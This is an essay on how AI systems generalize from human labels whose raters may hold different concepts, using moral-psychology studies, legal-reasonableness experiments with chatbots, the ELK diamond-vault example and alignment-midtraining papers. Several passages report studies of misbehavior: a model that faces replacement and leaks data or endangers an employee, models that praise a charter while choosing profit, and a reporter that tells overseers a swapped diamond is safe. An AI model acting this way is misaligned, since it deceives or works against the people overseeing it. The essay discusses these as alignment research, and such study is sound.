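Hong and colleagues found that people who chose the same label often gave different kinds of reasons, although people who gave the same kind of reason usually chose the same label. The categories of reasons partly explain the second finding, because someone who points out that the text doesn't mention something will nearly always answer "neutral".

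People who give the same label nearly always share a concept. In one sentence pair about an author's hunches, the second sentence claimed that the hunches weren't realistic. Two people gave much the same reason for their labels, that the text doesn't settle the matter, but one answered "neutral" and the other "contradiction". They seem to have read the text the same way but disagreed about what the labels mean.

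Annotators also differed in the kinds of reasons they gave. One of the four in LiveNLI appealed to general knowledge about the world in 54 percent of explanations, while two others who worked on the same items did so in 20 and 16 percent. They may have interpreted the sentences differently, or just explained the same interpretation differently.

### Principles people use but can't state

To tell these apart, researchers need evidence of the principle people use that doesn't depend on what they say about it. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) got this evidence in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* by using pairs of cases that differ in only one respect.

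In one set of cases, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge into its path, so that his body will slow it down. The other cases change one thing about what Evan does:

| Case to compare with Evan's | Principle that makes a difference | Adequate explanations, over six pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Jeff could stop the man from falling and doesn't | Causing harm is worse than allowing it | 81% |
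| Frank pushes the man with his hands | Harm through physical contact is worse | 60% |
| Dennis diverts the boxcar to a side track, which also drops the man in front of it | Harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect | 32% |

The researchers used 18 such pairs, six for each principle, and 332 people rated every case on a scale from forbidden to obligatory. In 17 of the pairs, the average ratings differed significantly in the direction the principle predicts. The researchers then showed people pairs they had rated in line with a principle and asked them to explain their ratings. The researchers counted an explanation as adequate if it named a difference between the cases that could account for the ratings.

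Most people could explain why they judged Evan more harshly than Jeff. For pairs like Evan and Dennis, fewer than a third of the explanations were adequate. In 22 percent of them, people admitted they didn't know how to justify their answers, and in 17 percent they denied any moral difference between the cases. People could usually identify physical contact as a reason for their judgments, but some then rejected that reason, including one who wrote that the view was "hard to justify now".

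Some people may have had no principle to state. On most of the means-and-side-effect pairs, average ratings of the two cases differed by half a point or less on a seven-point scale, so some people will have rated the cases differently by chance. But the differences were just as small on four of the six contact pairs, and people explained contact pairs about twice as often overall. The gap in explanations remained when Cushman and colleagues allowed for the size of the differences.

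*A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) reported that people's judgments fit the same principle about means and side effects, but that most people failed to justify them. The judgments varied little with religion, education or nationality within the range of people sampled. This suggests another way to read Toulmin's story about the Protestants and Catholics on the National Commission. The members may have shared a principle that none of them could state, and each may have explained the verdict in the terms they knew.

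Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues had described a more extreme case in 2000, in which people hold on to a moral judgment after they run out of reasons for it. They called this moral dumbfounding. They interviewed 31 students about a story in which an adult brother and sister decide to have sex once. The siblings use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterward. Whenever a student objected, the interviewer replied that nobody had come to any harm. At the start, 20 percent of the students thought the siblings' behavior was acceptable, and by the end only 32 percent did. Many of the others said they knew it was wrong but couldn't explain why.

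Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had reasons but had stopped giving them. They put the story to 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved. Reminding the students that nobody had come to harm changed no one's mind, and 15 endorsed a statement that they had no strong reason but felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 said they couldn't believe that the siblings and those close to them would suffer no bad consequences. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency to 17 students, all 17 agreed that they had been wrong to drop their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured to drop them, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if harm were impossible.

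In another study, researchers looked among 53 students for any who really had no reason for their verdict. Fourteen believed the siblings had come to no harm and also thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of those 14 had still disapproved of what the siblings did. In interviews, one of the four withdrew the verdict, one gave up the principle, and one explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks, which left one of the 53 students dumbfounded.

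The count of one in 53 is very strict, because a student who expected harm counted as having a reason even if she expected it only because the act already seemed wrong to her. Royzman and colleagues accept that this may happen. Their samples were also small and made up of students, as Haidt's was. But Royzman and colleagues show convincingly that people can stop giving a reason while still believing it.

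Cushman and colleagues criticized the dumbfounding interviews on other grounds. A student who says that sex between siblings is just wrong has stated a principle that accounts for the verdict, but can't justify that principle. In Sunstein's terms, the student, like many judges, has a low-level principle and no theory.

Different explanations are weak evidence of different concepts. Suppose two raters label a message as harassment. One writes that the sender insulted the woman, and the other that she had already told him to stop. They may have different concepts, or they may both care about both facts and have each mentioned the one they noticed first. They might also both be responding to something neither put into words, such as whether the man seemed to want to frighten her.

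Having the raters label two more messages would help more than longer explanations. One could be a single insult to a stranger, and the other a polite note to someone who has asked the sender to stop. If the raters agree on both, their explanations probably differed only in emphasis. Raters whose explanations match need the same check, because two raters who both write "abusive" may disagree about what counts as abuse.

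### Chatbots and reasonable notice

The same caution applies when researchers compare the verdicts of AI models with those of people. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions about legal reasonableness to 500 people and 26 models, which six companies had released in 2024 and 2025. One question was how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home for repairs. About half of the people gave the amount they thought reasonable, and the rest gave the ideal amount. The models gave only reasonable amounts. Each model answered each question twenty times and was told to give a number and no reasoning.

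Patel and colleagues conclude that the models generally track human judgment. They found no detectable difference on two questions, about delays to a building project and a coworker's inappropriate comments. On most of the others, the models' answers fell within the human range but bunched together much more tightly. There were also some large gaps, which tended to favor governments and companies:

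| What is reasonable? | People (median) | Models (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of profits a carmaker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on working for a former employer's competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

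The researchers also write that no average was wildly different from the human one, which is hard to reconcile with 10 days against 90.

The 90 days may come from US immigration law, which generally gives the government that long to remove someone after a final order. A model could have learned the number without forming any view about how long is fair. Models could also be repeating a legal number where they agree with people. Nearly all the models answered 24 hours to the question about landlords, and California law presumes that 24 hours' notice is reasonable. A tenant might give the same answer because she would want a day to tidy up. If she then learned that the tenant in the question works nights and sleeps during the day, she might ask for more notice, but a model that was repeating the statute would still answer 24 hours.

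The study couldn't distinguish these possibilities, because the researchers collected no reasons and didn't vary the facts. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's “Reasonable”?* (2026), the university's summary, nevertheless suggests that chatbots can mimic human reasoning. The results support only a claim about answers, though that claim is still useful. A model with no grasp of what people find reasonable would be unlikely to come close on so many unrelated questions, and a lawyer who only wants to guess what ordinary people think about an ordinary case may not care how the model produces its answers.

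Experiments that vary the facts of a case come closer to testing the grounds for people's judgments. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) adapted three earlier studies of people into randomized experiments on language models, with more than 10,000 simulated judgments. Leading models followed the patterns of ordinary people's judgments even where these depart from legal doctrine. For example, they rated hidden fees as more enforceable than fair, as consumers tend to. Repeating legal textbooks wouldn't produce this pattern, but the models' training data might have included descriptions of the original experiments.

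### What an annotation project would have to collect

None of these figures directly estimates how often people who agree on a label would also agree on new cases. An annotation project could measure this for its own labels, but collecting more labels of the usual kind would hardly help.

Suppose two raters have concepts of harassment that differ on 1 percent of ordinary messages, and each also makes careless mistakes on 5 percent. They would disagree on about 103 of 1,000 ordinary messages. Two equally careless raters with the same concept would disagree on about 95, which is too close to tell the two pairs apart reliably. But on 20 messages chosen because the first pair's concepts give different answers, that pair would disagree on about 18 and the second pair on about 2.

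The project needs cases that the likely concepts would label differently. It can use raters' explanations to find them, though explanations prove little by themselves. If some raters mention insults and others mention a request to stop, the project can write pairs of messages that differ in only one of these respects. It should record each rater's answers separately, because a majority label hides which raters would disagree on later cases.

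Raters should also see some messages twice. A rater who makes mistakes 5 percent of the time will contradict herself on 9.5 percent of the repeats, and two such raters with the same concept will disagree just as often. Only disagreement above that rate suggests that their concepts differ.

The project should ask raters to explain each label when they choose it, and let them give several reasons. It would help to ask what change to the message would have changed the label. The project should also ask what raters believe about the facts, as Royzman's team did. A rater who takes a message for a joke between friends may have the same concept of harassment as one who thinks a stranger sent it.

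All this takes a lot of work, so a project might do it only for categories in which a wrong guess about new cases would do serious harm. Checking every kind of case also becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Three yes-or-no features give eight kinds of case, but twenty give more than a million. The raters may therefore still differ on some combination that nobody has shown them.

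## How an AI should generalize from verdicts people agree on

An AI that learns from people's labels has to label new cases, usually without knowing whether those people shared a concept. Suppose a planning office trains an AI to screen applications, using only the verdicts on which all three marsh commissioners agreed. The commissioners protected organisms that, like the marsh plant, were natural, supported an ecosystem and might yield a drug. They refused protection to garden hybrids with none of these features.

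### Two labels and sixty-four rules

The three features make eight kinds of organism, and the commissioners have labeled two. A rule can give either answer for each of the other six, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit the labels perfectly. Each commissioner's own rule is among them, and so is majority vote:

| Organism | Natural? | Ecological role? | Medical promise? | Preservationist | Ecologist | Pharmacologist | Majority |
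|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh plant (labeled) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Protect | Protect | Protect | Protect |
| Wild sedge | Yes | Yes | No | Protect | Protect | Refuse | Protect |
| Woodland herb | Yes | No | Yes | Protect | Refuse | Protect | Protect |
| Snail | Yes | No | No | Protect | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Crossbred willow | No | Yes | Yes | Refuse | Protect | Protect | Protect |
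| Nursery reed | No | Yes | No | Refuse | Protect | Refuse | Refuse |
| Crossbred poppy | No | No | Yes | Refuse | Refuse | Protect | Refuse |
| Garden hybrid (labeled) | No | No | No | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Some of the other 60 rules are strange. For example, one protects anything with an odd number of features, which includes the snail but not the wild sedge.

Suppose the commissioners also label the snail, and the preservationist votes to protect it while the other two vote against. Each vote halves the number of rules that fit that commissioner's labels, from 64 to 32. Because the votes differ, no single rule fits all three commissioners' labels. Any of the six unlabeled kinds would have had the same result, because each divides the commissioners two to one.

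How much else the AI learns depends on what it already knows. If it knows that each commissioner cares about exactly one feature, it can infer that the preservationist cares about naturalness, the only feature the snail has. It still can't tell the ecologist's rule from the pharmacologist's until those two commissioners vote on something like the reed. If the office records only the majority's verdict on the snail, the AI learns much less. The 32 remaining rules then include the ecologist's, the pharmacologist's and majority vote, and the record doesn't show that anyone disagreed.

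### The honest reporter and the human simulator

Rules that fit the same labels can also differ in whether they follow the facts or people's beliefs about them. This makes it hard to elicit latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, introduced the problem with the example of an AI that guards a diamond.

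The AI runs a vault whose machinery is too complicated for people to follow. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a series of actions will do and what the camera will show. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train the reporter only on cases where they are confident of the answer.

Two different reporters would do perfectly in this training. The direct translator finds whatever in the predictor's state corresponds to the diamond's location and puts it into human terms. The human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the video. The two differ when the AI finds a plan that the camera can't detect, such as swapping the diamond for a fake. The predictor has to represent the swap to get the video right, but the human simulator will still report that the diamond is safe. Correct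 labels don't favor the direct translator, and mislabeled cases favor the human simulator because it copies people's mistakes.

Similarly, suppose the developer at the marsh digs up the rare plant and leaves a convincing plastic copy. All three commissioners would look at a photograph and vote to protect it. An AI that imitates their votes would do the same, even if it had worked out from other evidence that the plant was plastic.

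The commissioners would all change their votes on the plant if they learned it was plastic, but they disagree about the snail even though they already know the relevant facts. An AI that announced that the snail really deserves protection would be taking the preservationist's side, not revealing something the commissioners had missed.

Christiano and colleagues set aside questions that have no clear answer. If an AI assembles a strawberry from scratch, for example, they expect it to get the strawberry's history right, including whether it came from a strawberry plant, but not to settle whether it is a real strawberry. Likewise, if someone secretly replaces a chair with an identical one, the AI shouldn't claim that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

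An AI could treat the nursery's reed this way. People differ on whether "natural" includes crossbred plants, but whether a nursery crossed this reed is a matter of fact, and a commissioner who had thought it was wild would want to know.

Some researchers dispute that the line between facts and values is this clear. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, reject the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would converge on one ethics. They have the same doubt about facts, because communities also differ over what counts as good evidence. Yet they still distinguish disagreements that better information might resolve from those that come from incompatible values. That distinction is enough to separate the plastic plant from the snail, at least among three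 people who would all accept a laboratory report on the plant.

### Extending the simplest rule

An AI could adopt the simplest rule that fits the labels. This is often sensible when a single rule produced the labels, but the commission's labels came from three. If the simplest rule is the one that uses the fewest features, the three commissioners' rules tie at one each, and the AI needs another way to choose between them. Which rule is simplest also depends on the AI's concepts. For an AI with a single concept for "useful to people" that covers both riverbanks and drugs, "protect what is useful" would be as simple as "protect what is natural".

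In neural networks, earlier training can break such ties. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, taught language models to choose a ship for a trading run. In the examples for fine-tuning, the last stage of training, the most profitable choice was always the one that a charter of fair rules required. Before fine-tuning, the models went through midtraining, in which they were trained on a large body of documents. Some models were trained on documents describing dispatchers who maximize profit, and others on documents describing dispatchers who follow the charter.

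The researchers then tested the models on cases where profit and the charter conflicted. The models with the profit documents made the profitable choice 92 percent of the time, and those with the charter documents followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Both groups had the same fine-tuning examples, so a developer who simply lets a model extend its labels to new cases may be relying on whatever the model learned earlier.

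A preference for simplicity can also favor the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues show this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. They imagine people who see only large objects made of many cells, not the cells themselves. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, while a human simulator needs only the people's rough ideas about how objects behave. If the patterns are large enough, simulating the people is simpler.

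Another way to favor the honest reporter, proposed in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, is to reward reporters whose answers vary more or are harder to predict. But a human simulator could earn that reward by picking at random among the situations a person would think possible, using the predictor's state as a source of randomness.

### Acting only where the rules agree

A more cautious AI could keep every rule that fits, act only where those rules all give the same verdict, and otherwise abstain or ask. But if it keeps all 64 rules, it will never act on a new kind of organism, because for each unlabeled kind the rules split 32 to 32 on whether to protect it. To act on new kinds, it needs an assumption that eliminates some of the rules.

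If we assume, plausibly, that an extra good feature never counts against an organism, 18 rules remain. They still differ on all six unlabeled kinds, since 5 of them protect an organism that has only a given feature and 13 protect one that has only a given pair. But some new labels now settle more than one kind. Once the preservationist votes to protect the snail, only 5 rules fit her labels, and all 5 also protect the sedge and the herb. The ecologist's vote against the snail leaves 13 rules and settles no other kind.

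Even if the AI knew each commissioner's rule exactly, it would find them unanimous on only two kinds out of eight. This area of agreement may be too small to be useful, an objection critics also make to the shared-agreement rule for plurality decisions. The objection is weaker when most real cases are easy. Suppose half of all organisms are wild and half are ornamental, and each feature is present in 90 percent of wild organisms and 10 percent of ornamental ones. If the features vary independently within each type, all three are present or all three are absent in 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73 percent, of cases. If there were ten commissioners who each cared about a different feature, the figure would be only 35 percent.

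The evidence from AI training is mixed. Razeghi notes that in a large share of the examples used in alignment training, the principles conflict or none clearly applies, and that annotators sometimes disagree even when all the relevant principles favor one answer. Buyl and colleagues add that more specific principles can reduce conflict but may leave more cases uncovered.

Better drafting can still help a great deal. An AI that stopped whenever its judges disagreed would stop far less often with Cisco's long definitions than with many of the abstract rules He and colleagues tested.

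Abstaining is also a choice. If nobody may build without a permit, an AI that declines to decide protects the marsh. If anyone may build unless an official objects, the same silence lets the developer drain it. So the office has to choose what happens while a case is waiting, and it should usually prefer whatever it can undo. The commission can permit drainage next month, but it can't bring back an extinct plant. (A delay that never ends is a refusal, and the developer could fairly complain about that.)

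The office also has to decide how sure the AI should be before it acts without asking. Suppose asking costs $50 in staff time and always produces the right answer. If a mistake would cost $500, as one about the route of a footpath might, the AI should ask when its chance of being wrong is above 10 percent. If a mistake would destroy something worth $1 million, it should ask when the chance is above 1 in 20,000. Requiring strict unanimity would apply the same standard in both cases.

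Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, suggest that an AI's willingness to ask people questions might show how closely its goals match theirs, because a badly aligned system loses more when people overrule it. But they warn that the number of questions alone would be a poor measure, because a system could ask about matters on which it already agrees with people and act on the rest without asking.

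The commissioners' agreement doesn't help with the plastic plant, because all three would vote to protect it. The AI would stop only if it had kept a rule that uses evidence beyond the photograph.

### Predicting how people would split

An AI can predict how different people would vote instead of looking for one rule. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues did this in 2022 with jury learning. Their model predicts how individual annotators would label a comment, for instance as toxic or acceptable. The user chooses what kinds of people sit on a jury, and the model predicts the jury's verdict. When the researchers asked practitioners to choose diverse juries, 14 percent of the classifications changed.

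A jury with one commissioner of each kind would vote two to one against protecting the snail, while a jury of two preservationists and an ecologist would vote two to one to protect it. Someone still has to decide whose views count, but jury learning makes that decision visible, which is better than leaving it to a tie-break inside a network.

The AI could only predict more unanimity from the commission's two unanimous labels, so the office has to collect separate votes on disputed cases. Asking a chatbot the same question many times is a poor substitute, because its answers are likely to vary much less than people's.

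A prediction of "one-third protect" can also mean two things. The AI may be confident that one commissioner in three would protect the snail, or it may think that all three would vote alike, with a one-in-three chance of protecting it. Asking one commissioner would be nearly enough to predict the vote if all three vote alike, but would be misleading if they are divided. The AI should therefore report disagreement among people separately from its own uncertainty.

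The more serious problem is that a model that predicts people's verdicts is a human simulator by design. It would forecast a three-to-nothing vote for the plastic plant. The office wants to forecast how the commissioners would vote if they had the AI's information, so it also needs the AI to report the facts honestly.

### Teaching the reasons

An AI might generalize better if it learned why people reached their verdicts. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, fine-tuned two copies of a small language model on the same stated cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more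 pro-American positions on economics and culture.

They also tried this on a more serious problem. In their tests, a model handling a company's email discovers that the company may replace it, and it can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. Documents explaining the principles it should follow, combined with examples of good answers in ordinary conversations, cut the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in another. Examples with written reasoning but no documents left the rates at 48 and 14 percent. (With many more examples of that kind, one of the models did about as well without the documents.)

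Li and colleagues then compared explaining five rules with adding detailed subrules of about the same total length. Both reduced misbehavior, but explanations did more to stop models from misusing a safety rule to justify harm. In one model, the rate of such misuse fell from 20 percent to 2 percent with explanations and to 12 percent with subrules. Anthropic similarly reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that examples of good behavior were often not enough, and that teaching Claude to explain why some actions are better was among the methods that worked best.

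The benefit was smaller on a more ordinary task, rating how natural a text sounds. In one comparison in *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025), adding explanations to the models' training labels reduced the average error on five of seven test datasets and increased it on two. Averaged over all seven, the error fell from 0.083 to 0.078.

The effects of teaching reasons can also be fragile. Baines and colleagues changed 164 of their 8,192 fine-tuning examples, or 2 percent, to favor profit over the charter. Models with the charter documents then followed the charter 13 percent of the time, down from 90 percent. When the researchers instead made 2 percent of the examples favor the charter, models with the profit documents made the profitable choice 46 percent of the time, down from 92 percent.

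This is a weakness if a few careless labels can undo a developer's explanations. But only those 164 examples distinguished the two motives. Maximizing profit fit every example the model saw, and following the charter fit 98 percent of them. The 164 examples did for the model what the votes on the snail did for the commission. This suggests that a few well-chosen labels can teach a model more than many documents can.

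More worryingly, the models that had switched to profit still discussed and supported the charter in conversation, about as much as those that hadn't. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for correct choices instead of showing them examples. Some models then quoted the charter in their written reasoning but made the profitable choice anyway.

Explanations also carry over only partly to rules the examples leave out. In one experiment, the fine-tuning examples illustrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. Documents covering all seven raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 percent in one model and from 26 to 37 percent in another. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with descriptions.

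OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) is more discouraging. The company trained a model on about 340 million tokens of mostly fictional material about AI systems that behave well, and then trained it to reason. In realistic tests where the model acted as an agent, it behaved no better on average than a model trained without the documents. Unlike in Li and colleagues' test, the documents described imaginary situations and were not followed by examples of good behavior.

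A general objection to teaching reasons is that people's explanations may be rationalizations. People can follow a principle that they can't state, as Cushman and colleagues found. But an explanation can be useful even if it isn't the real cause of a verdict, because the AI can use it to predict new verdicts. If the ecologist says she cares about ecosystems, the AI can ask her about the reed and check whether her vote fits that explanation. A reason people have publicly accepted can also be worth following for its own sake, as when lawyers hold a court to its published opinion.

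The commission faces the harder question of whose reasons to teach. The preservationist's reasons would lead the AI to protect the snail, and the ecologist's would lead it to refuse protection. Li and colleagues avoided this problem because they wrote the reasons themselves. The office could teach only the low-level principle that all three commissioners signed, which covers the only known population of a native plant when the developer has another site. That would respect their agreement, but it wouldn't help the AI decide about snails. Or the office could teach all three theories and tell the AI that the commission has never chosen among them, which would at least help the AI recognize when it needs to ask.

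### Adding rulings case by case

People often leave instructions incomplete and fill the gaps later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot with a worker whose contract pays for each box she carries across a room. If a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. She knows that if she breaks it, she may have to pay for it or lose future work, and people will blame her. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over.

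Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such gaps are largely unavoidable, because designers can't foresee every situation or describe it precisely. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, which can give far too many different answers for anyone to score in advance. A fixed rule against breaking vases wouldn't be enough either. If the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, the worker should probably break the vase, unless the patients consider it sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to consult the norms and institutions around them, as the worker does. Parties to a contract sometimes leave a gap on purpose, expecting a court with better information to fill it.

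A case repository is one way to do this for AI. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, started with 33 legal questions that people might ask a chatbot. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which facts affected how the AI should answer. For a question from the owner of a mobile game company, these facts included whether children play the games and whether advertisers also collect data. GPT-4 then wrote new versions of the questions that varied these facts. In the final stage, members of the public rate five types of answer to each question, from a refusal to specific advice, and fix any versions that make no sense.

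The ratings are meant to serve as precedents. Feng and colleagues warn that questions make weak precedents if they are ambiguous or if people have no firm view on them. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) points out that detailed cases also give people something concrete to discuss when they disagree.

However, an AI can't tell from precedents which similarities matter. Suppose the commissioners have protected the marsh plant and, by majority vote, refused to protect the snail. The next case is a wild sedge with no medical promise. It differs from the marsh plant only in medical promise and from the snail only in ecological role, so counting differences doesn't settle the case.

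*Alignment as Jurisprudence* finds this problem in current case-based methods, and objects that experts choose which facts to vary. It proposes that members of the public choose principles, a model generate borderline cases for those principles, and people judge the cases and explain their judgments. When people who started from different principles give the same answer, the model could treat that answer as an incompletely theorized agreement and reason from it. People would also discuss which comparisons between cases are good ones. This would produce better evidence than labels alone, but people may still disagree about comparisons after discussing them, as they do about principles.

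Some disputes would therefore need a procedure in which someone hears the dispute, issues a ruling and can correct it later. In Anthropic's public exercise, participants proposed both that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and that it should not be trained with "the principles of DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He and colleagues argue that AI developers have neglected the means that legal systems use to settle such conflicts.

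### Who decides the contested cases

Leibo and colleagues would spread these decisions among many authorities. In their position paper, which reports no experiments, they propose that AI systems take more account of context and keep learning from feedback, that communities shape the systems they use, and that users, developers, platforms and regulators share control. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be wrong for technical support, and two online forums can reasonably have different standards for harassment.

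This works well when each community can have its own answer. The marsh is a harder case because a developer can't drain it for the ecologist and leave it alone for the preservationist. Leibo and colleagues accept that communities often make claims on each other, and they rely on courts, legislatures and negotiation to keep such conflicts peaceful. In the snail's case, that means returning to something like the commission.

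Eric Alston and William Lehr give another reason to leave such cases to people in *On (Human) Adjudication*, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026). They identify three kinds of hard case: situations the law didn't anticipate, settled facts that a legal standard doesn't clearly cover, and conflicts between interests that have no common measure. They argue that an algorithm can weigh evidence only after someone has fixed the values to weigh it against, and that in a hard case fixing those values is the judge's job. They think this will remain true however capable AI becomes.

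The argument seems too strong as a claim about ability. An AI can propose a way to balance the snail against a new hospital, hear objections and revise its proposal, and human judges also bring values to a case. The argument works better as a claim about authority. Their office gives the commissioners the power to decide between their competing views, and the public can hold them responsible, but the people who labeled two kinds of organism did not give the AI that power.

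Alston and Lehr still see a role for AI in routine cases and in limiting bias and inconsistency, but they warn that using it in hard cases moves the political choice to whoever designs the system. The planning office's engineers would make such a choice if they broke the tie between the commissioners' rules or picked the jury.

The office can avoid most of this by giving the AI a narrower job. The AI could approve protection for plants that closely resemble the first one, and tell the commissioners when a plant turns out to be plastic or a reed turns out to be crossbred. It could refer the snail's case to them with a forecast of a two-to-one vote and each side's reasons, and prevent any bulldozing until they rule. The commissioners might then have to discuss what makes a living thing worth protecting, which their first unanimous vote had let them avoid.
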